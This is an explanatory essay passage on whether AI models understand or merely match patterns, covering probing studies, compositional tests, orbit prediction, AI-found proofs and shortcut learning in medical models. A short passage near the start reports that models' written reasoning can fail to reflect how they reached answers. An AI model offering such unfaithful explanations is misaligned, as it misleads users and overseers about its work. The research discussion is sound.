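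Interventions can also explain mistakes. Suppose a model writes "The keys to the cabinet is". If a probe of the model's activations classifies the subject as singular, and shifting those activations towards "plural" makes the model write "are", the error probably arose because the model represented the subject as singular, not because it had failed to learn the agreement rule.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this written trace shows how a model works only if the model uses it to reach the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of this written reasoning barely hurt performance. Millière and Buckner also cite experiments in which models trained on invalid or nonsensical traces sometimes did better than models trained on sensible ones. A plausible explanation written by a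 model is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

### A game board and a bridge

The best-known use of both methods is a 2023 study of Othello-GPT by Kenneth Li and colleagues. Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained it only on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. Each transcript lists the squares the players chose, in order, with no picture of the board and no rules.

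A model trained on transcripts of Othello games learned to predict legal moves, and probes could read the state of the board from its activations. Researchers then altered the activations so that they represented a disc of one colour as the other. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even though it no longer matched the transcript. The model had learned to track the state of the board, which the transcripts never described, and used it to predict moves.

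It is less clear how well the model had learned to track the board. Later work that Millière and Buckner cite suggests that it has no single procedure for working out the board. It seems to combine many local rules, some of which conflict, into a prediction that is usually right. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took models that had learned to predict Othello moves, trained them briefly on new tasks that depended on the board, and looked at how they generalised. The models tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained models to output the whole board, the models often produced boards with discs in the wrong places but the correct set of legal moves.

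This makes sense, since the original training rewarded only predicting moves. The models' record of the board was still useful for other tasks, even if it left out whatever predicting moves did not require. In one new task, a transformer had to say which player had more discs on the board. It was right 96% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75% of the time if it had not.

Othello has only 64 squares and a few rules, so researchers know what to look for, but in a general language model they first have to find the features. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic identified millions of them in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named it, described it in another language or showed a photograph. The feature reached its highest values only when the bridge was in the input. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its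 normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

This shows that the feature can control the output and is not just a by-product. But the experiment set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, so it is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use.

General and shallow mechanisms can also compete within one model. The argument "All mammals can fly; whales are mammals; so whales can fly" is valid, although its conclusion is false. Millière and Buckner report evidence that language models can form a general circuit (a part of the network that does a particular job) for arguments of this form, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the conclusion is hard to believe. The model can then misjudge a valid argument, as people also do.

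### Instructions that work against word statistics

A weakness of most language model tests is that the sensible answer is also the statistically likely one. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by using invented languages, each described in plain English without examples. The correct outputs were full of letter pairs, word orders and symbols that rarely or never occur in ordinary text, so a model that relied on familiar word sequences would get them wrong. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

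The study used five model settings: GPT-4o, Qwen with step-by-step "thinking" on, Qwen with it off, OLMo, and a base version of Llama with no training in following instructions. It collected 50 outputs for each model and rule.

The researchers used one set of tasks to check whether models just repeat odd material from the prompt. In one prompt, they listed rare letter pairs such as "qw" and asked for an ordinary English story. In another, they listed the same pairs, called them the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story in that language. If models just repeated the odd material, the rare pairs should have been about equally common in both stories.

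In a second set of tasks, models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb and mark it with "-qw". A stricter version required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb, although neighbouring verbs in English are usually related. In all five settings, the paired verbs were less similar under the stricter instruction. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly, apparently because of the extra requirement.

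The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one task, the first language marks the past tense with "-qw", the present with "-jx" and the future with "-kz". The second language marks the past with "-jx", the present with "-kz" and the future with "-qw". To translate a past-tense verb, a model has to change "-qw" to "-jx". If it copies the ending, it puts the verb in the future tense. This task had about 15 such constraints. Another had about 17 and required answers written mostly in numbers and punctuation that shared no characters with the prompt.

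| Model setting | Rare pairs when told to write English | Rare pairs when told to use the new language | Similarity to the correct answer in the number-and-punctuation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, thinking on | 2.1% | 63% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 57% | 0.06 |
| Qwen, thinking off | 4.2% | 40% | below GPT-4o, above random text |
| OLMo | 0.6% | 71% | 0 |
| Llama (base) | 0% | 0.04% | 0 |

All the figures are medians. The percentages are shares of all letter pairs in the output, and a similarity of 1 would be a perfect match. For GPT-4o, OLMo and Qwen with thinking on, the researchers removed extra material around the stories before counting.

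Four of the five settings used the rare pairs far more when the instructions called for them. Llama's results for the two stories were too close to tell apart. On the easier translation task, every setting did better than random strings, which is easy to do, but Qwen with thinking on sometimes matched the answer key exactly, which is not plausibly luck. On the harder task, most of the models did very poorly.

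Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that superficial word statistics cannot explain this behaviour, and that the models must have formed some abstract representation of what the instructions meant. They call the result an existence proof and say it is not evidence of human-equivalent understanding. They looked only at outputs, so they cannot say what the representations are, or whether a model that failed misread the rule or could not carry it out. The two story prompts also differed in more than the role of the letter pairs.

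These results refute the strong claim that token co-occurrence and similar surface patterns explain everything a language model does. Bender does not offer "stochastic parrot" as a testable hypothesis, but many people use the phrase to mean something like this, and they seem to be wrong. The models did worse on the number-and-punctuation task, which supports a weaker sceptical view that a model may have learned an abstract relation, such as tense or possession, and still struggle to apply it in symbols that look nothing like those in which it learned the relation.

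### New combinations of familiar parts

Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". Linguists call this ability to recombine known parts compositionality, and critics of neural networks have long argued that networks lack it. Compositionality is hard to test in a model trained on much of the internet, because the training data may include almost any construction. Researchers therefore often train small models from scratch on artificial data that omits certain combinations.

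Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen's *COGS* (2020) tests whether models can handle sentences that differ from their training data in specific ways. A model learns to translate English sentences into a logical notation that records who did what to whom. Some test items use a word in a new role, such as the object of a sentence when the training data had it only as the subject. Others use a new structure. For example, the training data might include "Emma saw the dog in the box", where "in the box" describes the object, but no sentences like "The dog in the box slept", where it describes the subject.

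The models were nearly perfect on new sentences of familiar kinds but poor on the new combinations, where the original transformer scored 35% overall and close to zero on new structures. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers now handle words in new roles almost perfectly on similar tests, but that they failed almost completely on new structures until researchers changed the tests.

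*ReCOGS* (2023) argues that models failed on COGS partly because of arbitrary details in its notation. COGS labels each thing by its position in the sentence, counting from zero, so "boy" as the fourth word becomes "boy(x₃)". For longer sentences, a model must write labels it has rarely or never written in that place, so it can fail even if it has learned the grammar. When researchers removed such quirks from the data without changing the meaning, ordinary transformers did significantly better on new structures.

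*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) argues that a transformer should be able to do the whole task, including the new structures. It bases this on a programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can compute. On this account, the difficulty is in learning the right solution from the data rather than in the network's design. That is encouraging for developers, but it doesn't help a user whose model has learned the wrong solution.

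Newer work has not solved the problem. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) studies nested expressions, like brackets within brackets, and treats failure at greater depths as a weakness separate from trouble with long inputs. It suggests that transformers lack anything like a stack, the data structure ordinary programs use to track which bracket they are in. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) reports that models learn linguistic structure during training and that this correlates with success on complex reasoning tasks, but that their ability to combine learned structures in new ways remains limited after further training.

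These experiments mostly use small or specially trained models, so their scores are weak evidence of how often the strongest models of December 2026 would fail. But the experiments do show that a model can get perfect results on familiar kinds of sentence and still fail almost completely on an unfamiliar kind.

### Predicting orbits without the law of force

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to tides and falling objects. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained on orbits learns Newton's law or only a pattern that predicts positions, like Kepler's ellipses.

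They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals, and trained a transformer to predict the next position. On new solar systems its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. According to Newton,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

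where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had been using this law to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict forces. Instead its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and for five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they applied the same procedure to a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities to work from, it recovered Newton's law every time.

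They also ran a small test on three general language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin, with an "outcome" for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt did not say that the outcomes were forces, but anyone who guessed that they followed the inverse-square law could have worked out the missing values with a calculator. In one prompt, the outcome at position (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun, r², is about 728 there, so the constant for that solar system is about 0.0212. At (−20.28, −15.66), r² is about 657, so the outcome should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were poor, although the models could certainly have recited Newton's law, so knowing a law evidently does not guarantee recognising when it applies.

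In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, two neighbouring bins were no more alike to the model than two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The model had to learn from data which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly, so it could not calculate distances well, let alone forces.

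Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers in their own model instead. At first, small errors built up until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew off, so they added random noise to the training data, which taught the model to correct for errors. Given 100 past positions, the model predicted orbits well. Probes could decode the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, but they decoded the force less precisely. The model was predicting orbits from their shape, as Kepler did, rather than from gravitational force, as Newton did.

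They then let the model see only the last two positions, which are not enough to fit an ellipse by tracing its shape. If the time step Δt is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

and the acceleration comes from the force. A model that has only two positions and predicts the third accurately must be working out something equivalent to the force. Probes could now decode the force almost perfectly. A change to how much of the past the model could see had changed which law it learned.

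Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so their result is evidence for the information condition but not for the use condition. They also studied a simpler version of the problem, in which all the data used the same time step. Their result still undermines any general claim that transformers cannot learn physical laws. It also shows that accurate prediction does not by itself lead a model to the law, since the model that fitted ellipses predicted better than the one that computed forces. The ellipse-fitting model used many past positions, which made it less sensitive to noise.

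The ellipse-fitter is therefore better at predicting the motion of planets like those in the training data. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a model with the underlying law would work in situations very different from its training data, though they did not test this. For instance, a comet that passes close to Jupiter leaves its old ellipse, and a model that can only fit ellipses cannot calculate where it will go.

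### New mathematical proofs

In 2026, language models settled several questions that nobody had answered, which they should not have been able to do if they only rearranged text that people had already written. The most famous result is the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but two counterexamples show more clearly how strong this kind of evidence is.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a function built from polynomials moves the points of a space around, and its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, so the function never flattens or folds the space near any point, then another polynomial function can undo it. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains that a counterexample needs this constant determinant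 and two different points that the function sends to the same place. Examples with one of these properties are easy to find, but for decades nobody had found one with both.

In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says the result did not change his view of what AI can do. There are a great many polynomials, and machines can check far more of them than people can. This objection is reasonable because checking a candidate takes only a calculation, so a system could succeed by trying enough candidates with little insight into any of them.

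That explanation works less well for the invariant subspace problem, which an internal Claude model settled in December 2026. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for transforming vectors. When the vectors are finite lists of complex numbers, every operator T multiplies at least one nonzero vector v by some number λ, so that Tv = λv. The line through v is then an invariant subspace, meaning that T maps it into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space of infinite lists with a well-behaved notion of length) also has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

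Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines how the proof builds an operator with no invariant subspaces. The proof starts with operators on finite-dimensional spaces that reduce every vector to zero if applied enough times. It then joins these into larger and larger systems, each of which still has invariant subspaces, and makes small adjustments at each stage so that the sequence converges to a single operator on the infinite-dimensional space.

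Checking a single subspace could not confirm the claimed counterexample, because the proof has to rule out every closed subspace. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reran the formal proof through three proof-checking programs, and it passed all three. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians had already found counterexamples in a broader class of spaces, and a proof-checker does not check whether a theorem is the one people wanted to prove.

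The model cannot have copied this proof, because nobody had written one. It is also implausible that a system could produce a long valid argument about infinitely many subspaces from statistics about which words tend to occur together. The claim that models "only recombine text" is therefore false if it refers to strings of words. It may well be true if it refers to ideas and methods, but human mathematicians also recombine known techniques, so it is then not much of a criticism.

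The proofs are weaker evidence about other subjects. Mathematics is unusually well suited to a system that learns from text, because a definition of a Hilbert space contains everything one needs to know about Hilbert spaces, while a patient's notes omit some of what matters about the patient. Developers can also train models on mathematics by checking their answers automatically, which few other fields allow on the same scale.

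Mathematicians can also discard failed attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain proof on each attempt. If its developers run it 5,000 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A proof-checker can then pick out a proof that worked. A doctor who asks a model about a patient usually gets one answer and has no program that can check it. The doctor therefore needs to know how often a single answer is right, which a published proof does not reveal.

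## Why correlations fail when conditions change

A hospital can estimate how often a model is right by testing it on past patients. The estimate applies to future patients only if they resemble the past ones in the respects the model relies on, and the test does not show what these are.

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes that answer right. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Relying on a shortcut does no harm while the correlation holds, so the damage usually comes when a distribution shift breaks that correlation.

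### A scanner mark and a true sign

Suppose hospital A scans its sickest patients on a machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the image. The mark appears on the scans of 90% of patients with a certain disease and 10% of patients without it. The scans also show a true sign of the disease, a shadow on the lung, which gives the right answer for 80% of patients, whether or not they have the disease. Training favours the mark because a model that uses it is right 90% of the time, more often than one that uses the shadow.

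A model could also combine the two. If half the patients are sick, and the mark and the shadow mislead independently of each other, then

odds of disease = (9 with the mark, 1/9 without) × (4 with the shadow, 1/4 without)

A patient with the mark but no shadow has odds of 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, a probability of about 69%. A patient with the shadow but no mark has odds of 4/9, a probability of about 31%. Even the best model for hospital A therefore follows the mark whenever the two disagree, and it scores 90%.

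In hospital B, the machines print the mark on half of all patients' images at random. The same model now scores 50%, although the shadow is still right 80% of the time. It also gives a patient with the mark and no shadow a 69% chance of disease, when the true figure is 20%. Testing the model on new patients from hospital A would not have exposed the problem, because their images carry the same informative marks.

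A model that used only the shadow would also be matching patterns, and it would still score 80% in hospital B, so pattern-matching does not always fail when conditions change. A correlation fails when it depends on something that changes. Understanding helps to the extent that it leads a system, or a person, to rely on the shadow.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than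 to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The team still decided against using the neural networks on patients. Another of its programs, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. According to slides by Caruana (2017), people with asthma also often seek care sooner.

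In the notation of causal inference, P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be true, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody makes X true. The programs estimated P(death | asthma) under the care that asthma patients normally received. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient with asthma home needs P(death | asthma, do(home)).

These can be very different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of asthma patients go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and the other 5% go home, where 30% die. Then

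P(death | asthma) = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.06

which is well below the 11% death rate among all the patients in the 2015 study. A hospital that trusted this figure and sent every asthma patient home might see 30% of them die. Even 30% could be too low, because doctors probably sent home the patients who looked least ill. To correct for that, an analyst can compare patients of equal severity s. Among asthma patients,

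P(death | do(home)) = Σₛ P(death | home, s) P(s)

This works only if s covers everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the outcome, and if some patients at every level of severity went home. Hospital records often leave out things that doctors noticed at the bedside.

The asthma rule therefore correctly predicted patients' risk under the care they usually received, but not their risk without it. Caruana (2022) notes that such a model would be good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. Using it that way would itself shift the distribution, since asthma patients would stop getting the care that had made them low-risk.

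The team knew several ways to stop the neural networks from treating asthma as protective. It still rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have rated them safe to send home.

By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a model that was both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for some pairs of features, and displays each score as a graph. On data from 14,199 patients it reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843. It learned the asthma pattern again, but this time an expert could delete or redraw the asthma graph. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause as with asthma. Patients with no blood urea nitrogen test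 also got lower risk scores, apparently because doctors tend not to order that test for people who look healthy.

A readable model helps only if its readers notice what is wrong. Any doctor would question the asthma graph, but a misleading pattern that sounds medically plausible could go unnoticed. The problem with the data also remains, because it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to collect better records.

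### X-rays that reveal the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes something close to the scanner mark in real images. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

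A neural network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sites, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have scored 0.861 on the first test. A second network, trained to identify where an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

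A network can recognise the hospital, but the pneumonia network might not have used this information. The researchers tested this by building training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia, varying only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the internal score rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital as a shortcut.

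The size of the loss is less certain. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the true AUC there could plausibly be between 0.745 and 0.885. Networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital. Also, people labelled the Indiana images, while software labelled most of the others.

The same problem arose again with COVID-19. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) report that nearly all the positive X-rays in one widely used collection came from a single source, and that networks learned to recognise annotations and image borders instead of the disease. They also warn that larger collections will not necessarily solve the problem, because merging data from several hospitals can create this kind of correlation.

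### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software used by many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model's coefficients were fixed, so they did not adapt to each hospital's patients. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

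The change of hospital explains only part of this gap. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The two AUCs therefore measure performance on somewhat different tasks.

The model may also have used a shortcut. Its inputs included antibiotic prescriptions, and a prescription, like an order for a blood test, reflects what the doctor already suspects, so it gives that doctor no new information. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the first version's poor results.

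Results also varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

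Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The first version scored from 0.65 to 0.84 there, and the new one beat it at every site. All four systems had tuned the new version beforehand, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from tuning and how much from the better design.

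Even after tuning, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. With thresholds chosen this way, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

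### Altered questions for language models

A language model could use patterns in exam questions to answer them, much as the X-ray networks used which hospital an image came from. Researchers test for this by changing a detail that should not affect the answer, or by removing the familiar answer.

An early and much-cited example is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple. They turned school mathematics problems into templates and varied the names and numbers, which lowered most models' scores. They also added irrelevant remarks, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%. When one problem mentioned that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average, some models subtracted those five from the total. The models tested are now long out of date, but the method is still useful.

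Suhana Bedi and colleagues applied a similar idea to medicine in 2025. They took multiple-choice questions from a medical exam and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that had worked out the diagnosis should choose the new option, because the diagnosis was no longer listed. All six models tested scored lower, by roughly 9 to 38 percentage points, and those trained to reason step by step lost the least. However, the drop doesn't measure shortcuts alone, because choosing "none of the other answers" requires ruling out every alternative, which is harder than recognising a correct answer. People would probably lose some marks too.

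*CARE* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines how training might cause the problem. When ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a lucky guess, it also strengthens the bad reasoning that came before it. The paper's method hides the question, shows the model only its own written reasoning and asks for the answer again. It rewards the attempt only if the two answers match. It also filters out attempts that were very easy or very unlikely for the model.

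They compared three versions of a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. On the ordinary exam questions the versions were almost level:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Drop after irrelevant symptoms were added |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 73.5% | 13.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.8% | 15.3% |
| CARE | 75.0% | 3.8% |

Exam scores differed little between these versions, as with the two models in hospital A. Three human experts read the reasoning on 500 questions that both reinforcement-learning versions had answered correctly. They judged that 45% of explanations from ordinary reinforcement learning relied on shortcuts and that 86.2% of those from CARE were valid.

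Zhou and colleagues describe hiding the question as imitating a do() intervention, but it intervenes on what the model can read, not on a patient. The check can also miss bad reasoning, because if the last line names the diagnosis, the model can repeat it however bad the earlier lines were. The smaller drop therefore supports the method better than the theory behind it does.

A single word can also work as a shortcut. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked a model with 8 billion weights whether hospital discharge notes showed each of 16 diseases, then changed one word that gave the patient's gender. The clinical evidence stayed the same, but the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. They also cite a 2024 study in which changing a patient's gender or race affected GPT-4's ability to rank the correct diagnosis first in 37% of cases.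 Gendered stereotypes cause similar errors in translation.

Their remedy tracks which answer the model favours at successive layers and uses the pattern to decide whether to change the final answer. It corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Even with the remedy, changing the gender word altered 38% of the answers for hypertension, the worst case.

Shifts also happen without anyone altering a question, because new users ask for different things. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained small language models on prompts from one period, place or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. The average "loss" of 73% they report is the share of head-to-head comparisons, judged by GPT-4o, that these models lost to models trained on the new kind of prompts, not a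 fall in accuracy. This is good evidence that matching the training data to the users helps, but it does not show how often the losing answers were wrong.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of December 2026. Those models all reason at length before they answer, and Bedi's results give some reason to expect that they would lose less. But the CARE experiment gives a reason not to infer this from high exam scores, because ordinary reinforcement learning slightly raised the model's exam score and made it more fragile. A hospital that wants to use a current model could test it by adding irrelevant symptoms to a few hundred of its own cases.

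### Learning causes from text

The pneumonia programs had only a table of patients to learn from, and a table does not by itself show what causes what. For any two features,

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

so the same records fit the theory that X causes Y, the theory that Y causes X, and the theory that something else causes both. Records of more features can sometimes narrow this down, given further assumptions, and an experiment can often settle it.

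Text contains more than such tables, because people also write down the results of their experiments. A report of a randomised trial describes in words P(Y | do(X)), what happened when chance decided who got a treatment. Medical writing also discusses the dangers of asthma, and the 2015 paper explains why the pneumonia records are misleading. A language model can therefore learn causal facts without running experiments, much as a medical student learns most of them from lectures and books.

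A model that has learned a causal fact may still fail to use it. In the orbit test described earlier, language models that could have stated Newton's law failed to apply it to the numbers they were given. Many important causes are also local. No textbook mentions that hospital A scans its sickest patients on the machine that prints marks, so a model trained on every textbook could still wrongly rely on those marks to predict illness if developers then tuned it on hospital A's images.

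### Shortcuts in human judgement

Researchers often call shortcut learning the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. People take shortcuts too. In slides from 2022, Caruana warned that when a model's risk estimate jumps at a round number, the cause is almost always human behaviour or policy. A patient's body doesn't change suddenly on their 80th birthday, but doctors may start to treat them differently.

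A doctor who moves from hospital A to hospital B has an advantage over the model, because a colleague can explain that the marks mean nothing there and the doctor can adjust at once. A doctor's bad habit also affects only that doctor's patients, while a widely sold model can repeat one mistake in hundreds of hospitals. But a model is much easier to test. Researchers can run it on thousands of X-rays with and without the mark, without it tiring or guessing what they are looking for. To find out whether models rely on shortcuts more than doctors do, researchers would have to give both the same altered X-rays.

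### Which remedies work

The benchmark by Müller and Berens compares several remedies for a shortcut that the developers already know about. One task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The researchers chose training images so that 95% showed either men with the condition or women without it, which meant that a network could usually predict the diagnosis from the patient's sex alone. They then tested the networks on ordinary images, on images where sex and disease were unrelated, and on images where the correlation was reversed.

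The simplest remedy, rebalancing, shows the network the rare combinations more often. If 1,000 training images include 475 men with the condition and only 25 without it, each of those 25 has to appear about 19 times. Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to guess the patient's sex from the first network's internal numbers, and trains the first network to make it fail. A further method splits those internal numbers into one set for the disease (z₁) and one for sex (z₂), and minimises

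loss = classification error + λ × dependence between z₁ and z₂

where λ sets how heavily any overlap counts. One measure of dependence is distance correlation, which is zero only when the two sets are statistically independent.

| Method | AUC, ordinary images | AUC, sex and disease unrelated | AUC, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
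| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Rebalancing with distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Rebalancing alone produced nearly all the improvement here, and it takes little effort. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still identify the patient's sex from the disease numbers 67% of the time, compared with 54% when the researchers added distance correlation (50% would be chance). The network still held information about sex but apparently relied on it much less. In a second medical task, on eye scans, the combination was clearly better than rebalancing alone. When the correlation was reversed, the combination had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone.

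All these methods need someone to identify the shortcut and label it in the training images. Müller and Berens point out that a network may start relying on another shortcut once developers have dealt with the first.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Sidney Bender (2026) tested remedies for spurious correlations under harder conditions. Most of their training sets had only 800 images, with as few as eight for each rare combination of label and misleading feature. In one task, a network had to find breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose slides differed in colour. In the version with the stronger correlation between hospital and cancer, the network scored 99% on held-out images with the same bias as the training data, but 55.3% on a balanced test set. The best remedy raised the score on the balanced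 set to 81.3%.

The most consistent method in their study uses counterfactual images. A generator alters each training image until the network classifies it differently, and an expert then judges whether the altered image really shows the other class. If it does not, the image is added to the training data with its original label, which teaches the network that the alteration is irrelevant. This method gave the best average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests, but brought no improvement on the less strongly biased version of the breast cancer task. A second network trained on unbiased data stood in for the expert, so a real expert would need to judge the images about as well to get similar results.

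Unlike the other remedies in the study, the counterfactual method does not need anyone to label the shortcut in advance. In four of the nine tests, the researchers could not get good enough labels from a tool meant to find the groups automatically. They also had trouble choosing settings, because most of their validation sets held only two images of each rare combination. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a lucky guess can make a poor remedy look like the best one. Developers with so few examples in which the shortcut fails need to collect more, ideally from other hospitals, before they can tell whether a remedy has worked.

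## Context in translation

In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation, argued that computers would never translate well without human help. His example was a few lines about a boy called Little John, who was looking for his toy box and found it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and many languages have separate words for the two. Readers choose the playpen because they know a toy box does not fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a computer would need a universal encyclopedia to do the same, and he dismissed that idea as fantasy.

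Counting the words near "pen" would not determine its meaning. "The box was in the pen" and "The pen was in the box" contain the same words, but "pen" probably means an enclosure in the first sentence and a writing tool in the second.

The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave another example in 1972. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. If the demonstrators are women, a French translator has to write "ils" in the first sentence and "elles" in the second. To choose correctly, the translator has to know something about councils and protests.

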